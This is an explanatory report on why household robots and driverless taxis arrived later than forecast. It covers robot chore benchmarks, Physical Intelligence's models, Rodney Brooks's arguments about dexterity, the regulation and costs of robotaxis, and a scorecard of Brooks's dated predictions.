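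In 2010, a robot could already fold towels reliably. It succeeded in all 50 attempts, which implies with 95 percent confidence a success rate of at least 94 percent under the same conditions. But it was extremely slow, and its program relied on towels being rectangular, so the method did not extend to shirts.

Robots have since become much faster and can fold more kinds of things. Epoch AI reports that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, or about one every 100 seconds, with a success rate of 99.4 percent. An improved version folds about 40 shirts an hour. Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans, which take its robot at least ten times as long as they take a person. A T-shirt that starts inside out takes about twenty times as long.

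Holson argues in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that folding a shirt doesn't show that a robot is close to making lunch, because basic laundry folding is in a "sweet spot" for current techniques. In the usual method, a person guides a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The person feels little or nothing of what the robot touches and can do little more than open and close the robot's fingers. Holson estimates that the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres.

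Handling a towel leaves room for error. The robot can pinch it anywhere near the edge, the towel won't break, and a camera can show whether the grip has held. A two-centimetre error matters much more when the robot has a knife in the neck of a jar.

### Epoch AI's six chores

Epoch AI's 2026 review grades each task on a five-category scale. The lowest category, "early research stage", means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means they have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings. The top two categories are pilot deployment and production deployment, and none of the six household chores reaches either.

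| Chore | Grade | What robots have shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home | Commercial use on a family's mixed clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Putting things away and making beds in new homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting it | One robot that does the whole job |
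| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag through a building and into a lift | Pulling the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picking up a can, walking to a plant and pouring | Careful pouring and unfamiliar plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A peanut butter sandwich, an omelette, fried shrimp | Pasta, salad and new recipes |

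Robots are most advanced at laundry and tidying, the two chores they have shown they can do in new homes and with new objects. Cooking has the widest gap between what robots have demonstrated and the full task. Zippy, a pair of robot arms that professional chefs use to cook meat on a hot plate, adapts to what is in the pan, but people peel and cut the ingredients first.

The low grade for cooking partly reflects a demanding definition. Epoch AI requires a robot to make a pasta dish, a salad and a sandwich such as a BLT, including the chopping, and then to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot that could make only peanut butter sandwiches, however well, would fall far short. The definition seems fair for a household robot, since few people would pay for a machine that makes only one kind of sandwich, but the grade is weak evidence of how reliably a robot can make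 that one kind.

Robots typically work at a third to a tenth of human speed. The robot that made the peanut butter sandwich did better, taking about 2.5 times as long as a person. Epoch AI does not consider speed the main obstacle, because an owner can go out while the robot works. That is reasonable for laundry, but someone waiting for a sandwich might be less patient. Even so, a sandwich that takes ten minutes would be useful to someone who can't make one.

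### The Robot Olympics

Holson's article sets robot builders a challenge of 15 chores, arranged in five events with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. Making a peanut butter sandwich is the silver task in the tool-use event, between cleaning a window and using a key. IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* also includes a task in which the robot has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

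Holson expected the challenges to take years. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company started from a robot foundation model, a model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robot tasks. For most of the chores, it collected less than nine hours of new recordings and trained the model further on them. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold-medal results in three events and silver in the other two. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which ruled out one of the remaining gold tasks, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool the rules did not allow.

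Winning a medal required much less reliability than a household would. Across the tasks, the robots succeeded 52 percent of the time on average and got 72 percent of the way through. The tasks were very different, so the success rate for sandwiches may be higher or lower. The company thinks the sandwich is harder than the gold-medal key task, because the robot has to scoop with a knife and spread with delicate force. If a chore has 20 independent steps, a robot that succeeds at each one about 97 percent of the time and can't retry will finish the chore only about 52 percent of the time.

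To measure what the earlier robot training had contributed, the company also used the same method to adapt an ordinary vision and language model with no such training. This model completed none of the chores and got 9 percent of the way through on average. Nine hours of recordings are therefore enough only for a model that has already learned a great deal about moving and gripping from other tasks.

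### A bagel by spoken instruction

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, appeared in April 2026. According to the paper *π0.7* (2026), the model takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction such as "pick up the peeler". It then produces the next 50 small movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a new set, so it can respond quickly if something slips. A second model can give the first a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the step.

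Physical Intelligence kept many of the clumsy demonstrations that engineers usually throw away, along with recordings of its robots' own attempts. It labelled them with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, its instruction specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The company found that more data kept improving a model trained with these labels, even when the average quality of the data fell, while extra poor recordings could make a model trained without them worse.

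The same model made a peanut butter sandwich, sliced a courgette and replaced a bin bag about as well as separate models that the company had tuned for each job. For these tasks, the paper reports how much of the job the robot completed rather than how often it finished, so a robot that spread the filling and then dropped the top slice would still get most of the points.

The more interesting tasks are those for which the company had no robot recordings. The model could do some short ones without help, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked, because that takes up to five minutes and many stages. But a person could talk it through that task, or through toasting a bagel, one step at a time. The company then trained another model on these spoken instructions, and the robot did roughly as well with that model instructing it instead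 of a person. The air fryer was not completely new, since similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls these results the "first signs" of a model combining old skills to solve new problems.

Epoch AI found no robot that could learn a new recipe by building on earlier skills. Coaching partly meets this requirement. An owner who could teach a robot by talking to it would not need to wear a headset or move its arms, but would still have to be in the kitchen while it made its first sandwich.

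*RoboChallenge* (2025) lets developers compare their models on the same 30 tasks, using real robots. One task is to make a vegetable sandwich with a two-armed robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 45 percent for a model that handles all the tasks assigned to each type of robot, compared with 37 percent for a rival model, DM0. Developers had trained both models for these tasks, so the scores don't show how well the models would do a new chore.

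Many results in robotics also come from very few trials. A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74 percent, which would mean failing at about one sandwich in four. This is the same calculation that gives 94 percent for the 50 towels.

### Why robots have so little to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons. Self-driving cars had a similar advantage, because people drive every day anyway, and a car can record what its cameras see and how the driver uses the wheel and pedals.

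Nothing routinely records what hands do in kitchens, so a robot company usually has to collect data by buying a robot, hiring someone to operate it and resetting the scene after each attempt. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains about 1 million recordings from 22 types of robot, according to Live in the Future. If each recording lasted 30 seconds, the collection would total about 8,300 hours. Waymo's cars drive half a million miles a day, which at an average of 20 miles per hour is 25,000 hours of driving, roughly three times that total.

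The robot recordings are also less alike. Every car has wheels that steer and brakes that slow it down, so a lesson from one car usually applies to another. An arm with a two-fingered gripper and a hand with five fingers need different movements to open the same jar. Some skills do transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry recordings mostly on light, inexpensive arms, but π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of much larger industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings, changing the angle of its grip to suit them.

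Written instructions do not make up for a robot's lack of physical experience. Physical Intelligence compares them to telling someone how to play the violin, since the pupil still has to practise. People rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and it is hard to explain. The company therefore treats Moravec's paradox, the observation that playing chess is easier for machines than picking up a chess piece, as mainly a shortage of data. On this view, robots would learn to make a sandwich, as language models learned to write, if they had comparable experience to learn from.

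*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) offers some support for this by comparing a model that had extra training on broad robot data with a similar model that did not. On simple, familiar tasks, the model with extra training succeeded 92.5 percent of the time and the other 77.5 percent. In one test with longer tasks under unfamiliar conditions, they scored 82.5 and 47.5 percent, counting partial credit for completed steps. The extra training helped most with soft objects. Each task had only ten runs, but the difference is in the direction the developers expect.

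### Someone else's kitchen

A robot that practises in one kitchen can learn where the bread is, how the cupboard opens and what the peanut butter jar looks like. In another, the bread may be in a tin, the cupboard may have no handle and the peanut butter may come in a squeezy tube. No company can collect recordings in every customer's home before delivery, so the best measure of a robot's usefulness is whether it succeeds in a kitchen it has never entered.

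Physical Intelligence has tested robots in unfamiliar homes more seriously than most. The company reports that π0.5, its bedroom-tidying model, also cleaned up kitchens in such homes. It tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving the robot sequences of three to six instructions, such as putting items away or wiping up a spill. The *π0.7* paper reports that the model followed far more of these instructions than earlier models did.

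Six rooms are a small sample of the world's homes, and in the tests the robot received the steps as well as the goal, whereas someone who asks for a sandwich expects the robot to work out the steps. Epoch AI notes that adapting to a new building may be easier than adapting to the same kitchen in an unexpected state, such as with an almost full dishwasher or food dried onto the plates. Robots have hardly tried the latter. A sandwich-making robot would face similar problems every week, such as a nearly empty jar or a loaf with only the crusts left.

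A robot's training can also override its instructions. In Physical Intelligence's training recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the company told its models to do the reverse, the earlier ones tended to repeat what was in the recordings, while the newer model followed the reversed instruction much more often. A household has many rules that would seem odd to a stranger, such as which knife is for the butter and whose bread is gluten-free.

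Companies that already use these models in simpler jobs keep people available to step in. One company that packs orders says, in a statement published by its supplier Physical Intelligence, that success rates have risen with every new model and that its remote intervention team is less tired. One remote helper can serve many warehouse robots doing the same job, but would face a different kitchen in every home.

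### Better hands or more data?

Brooks believes the developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he starts from the three great successes of machine learning: recognising speech, labelling images and producing text. In each case, people had already found a way to record the important part of the signal for others to use later. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, photographers had cameras, and writing is thousands of years old. No device can yet capture what a hand feels when it opens a jar and play it back to another person or a robot.

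A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

The woman does eventually light the match, though, and a household robot could be four times slower than a person and still be useful. The film is therefore weaker evidence that robots need touch than it first appears. It doesn't refute Brooks either, because the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, and she had learned to handle matches when she could feel with her fingertips.

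Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most train a model to turn current sensor readings directly into the next movement. He suspects people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. The coaching experiments partly address this objection, because one model chooses the steps and another carries them out. But the robots still rely mainly on cameras to make adjustments.

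The Robot Olympics are the strongest evidence against Brooks, who had relied on Holson's account of what robots lacked, including force feedback and touch. Holson chose peanut butter because he thought spreading it required force feedback, and keys because he thought they required many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence then did both with cameras and two-fingered grippers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's response: "I was wrong on all those counts." But the average success rate across the chores was 52 percent, so it remains open whether cameras are enough to spread peanut butter nearly every time.

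Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence think that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. People operating robots remotely can do useful work even with crude grippers, which supports this view. But the company's shirt-folding test suggests that hardware matters too. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots, tried to fold a shirt with large industrial arms for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts, and the company's model, π0.7, succeeded in 80 percent. The operators could presumably fold a shirt with their own hands almost every time. Some of their failures came from using unfamiliar arms, and practice would help with those, but the rest probably came from working through grippers that have no sense of touch.

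Engineers are trying to give robots a sense of touch. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a glove that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force at their joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a commercial hand, the Sharpa Wave, with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about the same as the number of touch receptors in a human fingertip. These are the maker's figures, and a sensor count doesn't show that a robot can use the readings. Still, hands like this could start to produce the touch recordings that Brooks says nobody has.

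Brooks formally predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he says it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He also expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity, and he thinks grippers designed for particular jobs, such as handling fruit or clothing, will do better than copies of the human hand. Like Physical Intelligence, Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

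Physical Intelligence predicts that robots will need less and less data to learn new chores, and that they will learn increasingly from videos of people and from their own practice. Planning would then replace basic handling skills as the main obstacle. The company gives no date for this. Some makers of humanoids are bolder, and Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 percent of US households by 2030.

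Brooks and Physical Intelligence could both be right, because a robot with two metal fingers might make a decent sandwich in most kitchens by 2032 and still have a pathetic grip compared with a child's. They disagree more directly about whether cameras and broad data can make such a robot reliable without a good sense of touch. Someone could test that by sending one robot to 20 kitchens it has never entered, with the jar closed, the bread in a cupboard and nobody helping. If it made a sandwich in all 20, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 86 percent of the time in similar kitchens.

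## Was the delay caused by law, cost and promotion instead?

People don't need a permit to use a robot for housework, but a company usually needs government approval to run driverless taxis on public streets. It also has to pay for cars, depots and staff long before fares cover them. Executives who missed their target dates could therefore blame regulators or costs, while critics could say the dates had only ever been advertising. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the dates of permits, services and closures are enough to check several of them.

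### Did regulators hold the cars back?

The case for blaming regulators is strong in California, where many of the engineers worked. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published draft rules for public use of self-driving cars in December 2015 but began approving driverless tests only in April 2018, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. Until then, a company with a perfect driverless car would still have had to put someone behind the wheel. Fifty manufacturers had permits to test with a driver by February 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and a further authorisation to charge fares.

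If permission was the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have arrived on time in states that required little, such as Arizona. In 2015 its governor told state agencies to support testing, although a licensed person still had to monitor each car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Smart Cities Dive reports that he allowed cars with no safety driver on the roads in 2018, days after California made a similar decision. A company had to state in writing that its car met the legal requirements. Arizona now also requires a plan for dealing with the police, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*.

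Waymo's dates in three places show how long it took to use these permissions.

| Place | Driverless cars legal | Waymo's first driverless passengers | Waymo's driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | By March 2018 | Summer 2019, from a group of a few hundred | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Tests from April 2018, with a permit | March 2022, employees | Permit in November 2022 |
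| New York City | Not yet | None | None |

In Arizona, 31 months passed between the governor's order and October 2020, when Waymo opened its service to the public. Waymo had been testing around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since 2017, before the order (Waymo, 2018). Even in 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of its rides were driverless before the October opening (Waymo, 2020). *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (Waymo, 2022) reports that the service in the Phoenix suburbs was giving hundreds of rides a week, four years after Arizona had removed the main legal obstacle.

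Texas is further evidence. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. More than ten years later, in February 2026, Waymo began driverless service in zones of 25 to 60 square miles in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026).

California's rules did delay Waymo somewhat. Its first driverless test permit, in October 2018, covered Mountain View and neighbouring towns but not San Francisco. *Waymo to begin public robotaxi rides in San Francisco* (Wessling, 2022) reports that the company received permission in November 2022 to carry the public in San Francisco without a driver. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* shows that Waymo applied to charge for those rides on 12 December. The commission agreed eight months later, in August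 2023. That wait was a small part of the time between the first test permit and a paid service.

Arizona isn't a perfect test of the legal explanation. A company there could lose its permission after one bad crash, as Uber did after its car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and a death in Phoenix could have turned politicians in other states against driverless cars. These risks may be part of why Waymo moved slowly. But a company has less to fear if it has good evidence that its cars will avoid such crashes, and in 2018 nobody had that evidence.

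The legal explanation works best in New York. A one-year programme in 2017 relaxed the state's rule that drivers keep a hand on the wheel, but required a licensed driver, police supervision and $5 million of insurance, according to FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program*. The rule was still in the state's traffic code in January 2026, according to FindLaw's *Control of steering mechanism*. In February Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan to let cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt in to driverless pilots. Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* credits the plan's withdrawal to labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, says opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions kept Waymo out of the city while it operated in ten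 others.

Politics may well be the main reason New Yorkers can't hail a robotaxi in 2026. It is a poor explanation for the absence of robotaxis there in 2020, when Waymo's only public driverless service was in suburban Phoenix. Even if New York had offered permits then, it probably still would have had no robotaxis.

Regulators also impose limits because the cars drive badly in some situations. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its taxis had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software could miss ramp closures and construction zones.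 It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

After the November order, Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, where California's DMV has no authority. In 2012, Google's safety drivers still had to take over in construction zones, among other places. A company that could show its cars handled construction zones would have a good chance of getting the ban lifted, since the DMV has made that the condition.

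### What a driverless ride has to pay for

A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages but has to pay other people to do some of the driver's work. Brooks describes the slow spread of robotaxis in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In another post, he points out that Waymo pays agents to talk to passengers, in addition to its remote staff and gig workers.

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per ride, so the table below is an illustration based on assumed prices and the company's scale in early 2026 (3,000 cars, 400,000 rides a week and 70 remote agents on duty).

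| Cost | Assumption | Per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $150,000 over five years | $4.33 |
| Cleaning, charging and parking | $50 per car per day | $2.63 |
| Insurance | $10,000 per car per year | $1.44 |
| Remote assistance | $30 per hour for each agent | $0.88 |
| Engineering, mapping and testing | $1 billion a year | $48.08 |

A human driver who earned $25 an hour and gave two rides an hour would add $12.50 to each ride, more than the combined cost of the vehicle, depot, insurance and remote assistance. On these assumptions, a robotaxi can be cheaper to run than a taxi with a driver while the company still loses a lot of money. The engineering cost falls to $4.81 a ride if the company sells ten times as many rides, which is why robotaxi companies are eager to expand.

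Much of the high cost comes from what the cars can't do. Remote assistance is cheap in this example because one agent serves about 43 cars. If every car needed its own agent around the clock, it would cost about $38 a ride, three times the driver's wages. A company that still needs safety drivers also pays for both the technology and the driver it was meant to replace.

Limits on where the cars can drive also raise costs. Engadget suggests that losing access to California's freeways could change the length and price of Waymo's rides. If every trip, including the empty drive to the passenger, took 50% longer, a car would complete a third fewer rides, and its purchase price, spread over those rides, would rise from $4.33 to $6.50 a ride.

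From July 2028 California will also require robotaxi companies to provide local technicians who can help at the scene of an incident, and to use remote drivers based in the United States, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Legislators acted after stranded robotaxis had blocked streets, and would have had less reason to require the technicians if the cars had rarely got stuck. The technicians' wages will therefore be partly a result of the cars' technical limits, even though they will look like a cost of regulation in the companies' accounts.

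### When the money ran short

Investors turned against self-driving companies in 2022. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) cites an analysis of 14 autonomous-technology companies that had recently gone public. They had lost 81 percent of their value on average, and the lidar maker Velodyne had lost 95 percent. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in the same month that Amazon ended its tests of the Scout delivery robot.

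A shortage of money in 2022 cannot have caused GM to miss its 2019 target or Tesla to miss its 2020 one. The missed targets probably contributed to the shortage, since investors had waited through several of them, although the whole economy was also weakening. Oreskovic mentions a Bloomberg Businessweek article arguing that the technology would remain in testing until computers could reason somewhat like people, because nobody could predict every odd situation on the road. Waymo's record since then shows that this was too pessimistic, but the argument gave investors a reason to leave that was based on the cars' abilities.

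GM's exit is the best evidence that cost was a separate cause of the delay. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It said that expanding the business would take considerable time and resources in an increasingly competitive market, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping.

By then, though, Cruise was five years past its 2019 target. After the October 2023 collision, it had lost its permission to run driverless cars in California and had gone back to testing with safety drivers, so GM was paying for a large engineering company that earned almost nothing from fares. A cheaper programme might have survived longer, but GM would probably have been more patient with the costs if the cars had been carrying passengers at scale since 2019, as it had promised investors.

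Money does not appear to have been the main obstacle, because even the best-funded company missed the early dates. Waymo had Alphabet behind it and announced a $3 billion funding round in 2020, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo opens driverless autonomous vehicles to Phoenix public*. Two years later it was only beginning driverless rides for its own employees in San Francisco. Its funding mattered mostly because it let the company keep going until the cars were good enough.

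The pandemic also delayed self-driving cars, but probably by months rather than years. It interrupted Waymo's Phoenix service, which resumed in May 2020. It may have favoured driverless rides, because a car with an employee in front needed a barrier between the employee and the passengers. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public first and planned to bring back cars with employees once it had fitted the barriers.

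Ford cited the pandemic when it moved its launch from 2021 to 2022, but its partner Argo still hadn't opened driverless rides to the public when it closed in October 2022. GM's subsidiary Cruise had given up on its 2019 launch date before the pandemic began.

### Did early dates bring in money?

A company that says its cars are nearly ready may find it easier to raise money, hire engineers and sell its products. Brooks says promoters of new technologies try to "manipulate capital markets through their promises". He may be right about some of them, but he offers no documents showing that anyone chose a predicted date for that purpose.

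GM's 2018 deal with the SoftBank Vision Fund comes closest to a written link between readiness and funding. The fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million at the start and $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial deployment. GM's shares rose about 13 percent on the day the deal was announced, whereas they had fallen slightly when GM gave investors its 2019 date. The deal shows that investors would invest large sums in a business that did not yet have a working product. But it held back more than half the money until the cars were ready, so GM stood to gain from meeting its date as well as from announcing one.

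The link between Tesla's robotaxi forecast and its fundraising is inferred from their timing. In April 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis, and less than two weeks later Tesla set out to raise up to $2.7 billion by selling shares and bonds. The company had just lost about $700 million in one quarter and might have needed the money regardless of the forecast. Tesla's sales of Full Self-Driving are a clearer case of a promise bringing in money, because customers paid in advance for software that Tesla had not finished.

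Incentives do not seem to explain the early dates, since many people with no cars or robots to sell gave them too. Anthony Foxx, a cabinet secretary, and Juniper Research, which sold market forecasts, made predictions that proved far too early. Brin had a project to promote, yet his forecast about riding in a self-driving car was among the better ones.

This comparison is imperfect, because officials may want to seem modern and research firms get more attention for predicting large numbers. Some may also have believed what the companies told them. GM's spending is easier to interpret, because executives who privately thought robotaxis were decades away would have been unlikely to spend more than $10 billion on them.

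Promotion also explains only part of a missed forecast. It can explain why an executive predicted 2019, but a more cautious announcement would not have changed when the car worked.

### The pull of a demonstration

People can also predict a technology too early without trying to sell anything. One common reason is the planning fallacy, in which people estimate how long a project will take by imagining their own plan going well, and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. A demonstration strengthens this mistake because it shows them something that looks like the finished product.

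In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks describes a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The story was about a taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat. Mahan's 2015 ride in Austin was much more impressive because the car itself drove him on public roads. But Waymo needed five more years to offer driverless rides to the public in one suburban area.

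Brooks argues that forecasters confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long Brooks thinks it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons, from a 1943 model to image labelling in 2012 |
| Generating hype | Often a year or less | "AI agents" on San Francisco bus advertisements |
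| Deploying a good product at scale | 20 years or more, and longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes |

He notes that once a technology works in the laboratory, researchers often announce major improvements every six months or so. Observers can easily expect deployment to be as fast. GM's 2017 forecast had this weakness, because faster progress in tests did not give GM a safe way to remove the driver or a fleet that could serve a whole city.

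Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987 and first rode in one of Google's in 2012. On his account, a forecaster in 2015 should have expected wide deployment well after 2030. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks also says that a field of research he contributed to 40 years ago, now important to drones and mobile robots, took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

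His time scales are useful as a warning, but they are rough. He chose the examples, and some products spread much faster. Most American adults had a smartphone within about six years of the first iPhone, though mobile phones and their networks had taken decades to develop. Forecasters also can't use the time scales to judge when a laboratory result is solid enough to start counting the years of deployment, which people disagreed about in 2015.

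### Cars, parcels and homes

Missing capability explains most of the delay in self-driving cars up to 2020, when Waymo already had legal permission in Arizona and plenty of money. Law and cost explain more of what happened later, including which companies survived and which cities still have no service. Promotion and poor planning help explain why the promised dates were so early.

Parcels are different because a delivery is worth much less than a taxi ride. A courier who earns $25 an hour and makes 150 stops in eight hours costs $1.33 per stop. In the earlier example, a robotaxi replaces $12.50 of driving per ride, while a delivery machine has to do the courier's job for about a tenth of that. Brooks says today's food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator for when things go wrong. Cost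 could therefore keep couriers in work even after robots can climb steps.

The law was a serious obstacle for drones, as Bezos acknowledged in 2013. It was a smaller obstacle for ground robots in Arizona, which passed a law allowing "personal delivery devices" in 2018, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Companies still have no robot that can reliably get a parcel from the van to the door, so they cannot yet find out whether one would pay for itself.

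Law explains almost none of the delay in household robots. An owner needs no permit for a robot that cooks or tidies, although its maker still has to worry about injuries and lawsuits. High prices don't explain the delay either, because no company sells a reliable general household robot at any price. If price were the obstacle, very rich households would already have these robots, as they have private jets, and companies would be working out how to make them cheaper.

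A better argument about money is that governments and companies spent too little on the research. Brooks says he was too optimistic in 2018 that funders would respond to the coming shortage of people to care for the elderly. He has yet to see a robot that can repeatedly do even one job such as helping someone out of bed or washing them. The progress of Physical Intelligence, which was founded only in 2024, suggests that more money could have brought some household skills sooner. But researchers would have needed that money to discover how to make the robots work, so the lack of funding explains why the capability was missing and is not a separate cause of the delay.

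Promotion does plausibly explain the household forecasts, with the same limit as for cars. Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, complains that the "homes" in many humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Viewers may conclude that a household robot is nearly ready, but a real hallway may have shoes on the floor or a child running through it.

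## How were the forecasts scored afterwards?

Such publicity was one reason Brooks wrote his list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he wanted to temper what he saw as "irrational exuberance", including claims that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. He promised to grade himself every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Few of the executives who gave famous dates have done anything similar. Most of the scoring has come from a few bloggers who graded themselves or others, and from surveys of researchers whose predicted dates have now passed.

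### No earlier than

Brooks gave most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a certain year. He also gave a few a "by" date, and marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. As each date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks (2019) writes in *Predictions Scorecard* that he has never edited the original predictions, even to fix typing errors, and that he puts his updates in a separate column. In mid-2026, he retired the long tables and graded seven more dates early because he thought the outcomes were already clear (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

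| Prediction | Brooks's date | State in autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 | Right, unless Waymo's 2020 service in the Phoenix suburbs counts |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo counted 10 metropolitan areas in February 2026 | Right |
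| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | About 15 markets | Right, in his early verdict |
| Driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the start of 2025 | Disputed |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | None | First date right, second in doubt |
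| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration, in his view | First date right, second open |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Neither | Right, the second in his early verdict |
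| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | None | Right, in his early verdict |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Not yet | Open |

He gave his verdict on the 50 cities early because Waymo would need a fivefold increase in cities in 2027 to prove him wrong. It had service in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

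In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had held up well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Most of the predictions are "no earlier than" dates, which can be wrong only if the event comes early. Yet Brooks says that his product dates of 2030 and 2035 for a robot that can get around a home are "in real danger", because nobody has demonstrated one in a laboratory. He is evidently treating each date as roughly when he expected the event, as well as the earliest it could happen.

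If the dates are read only as lower limits, his record is nearly perfect but not very informative, since anyone who writes "no earlier than 2021" beside a list of difficult inventions will mostly be right. If they are read as estimates, he was usually too early, though by much less than the executives. Two of the taxi dates look good even as estimates. He wrote them a month after GM promised driverless taxis for 2019, and he was off by about a year on both the first restricted service and the first ten cities.

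*Overconfident Pessimism* objects to lower limits more generally, arguing that people who say a technology is too hard to predict cannot also be confident that it will not arrive for decades. Ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions. Brooks, however, does claim to know how slowly research ideas turn into products used at scale, and he left out subjects he did not know. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided he had no basis for it. Still, a lower limit can be overconfident even when an expert sets it, and the prediction about a free choice of stops probably was.

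### "Hemming and hawing"

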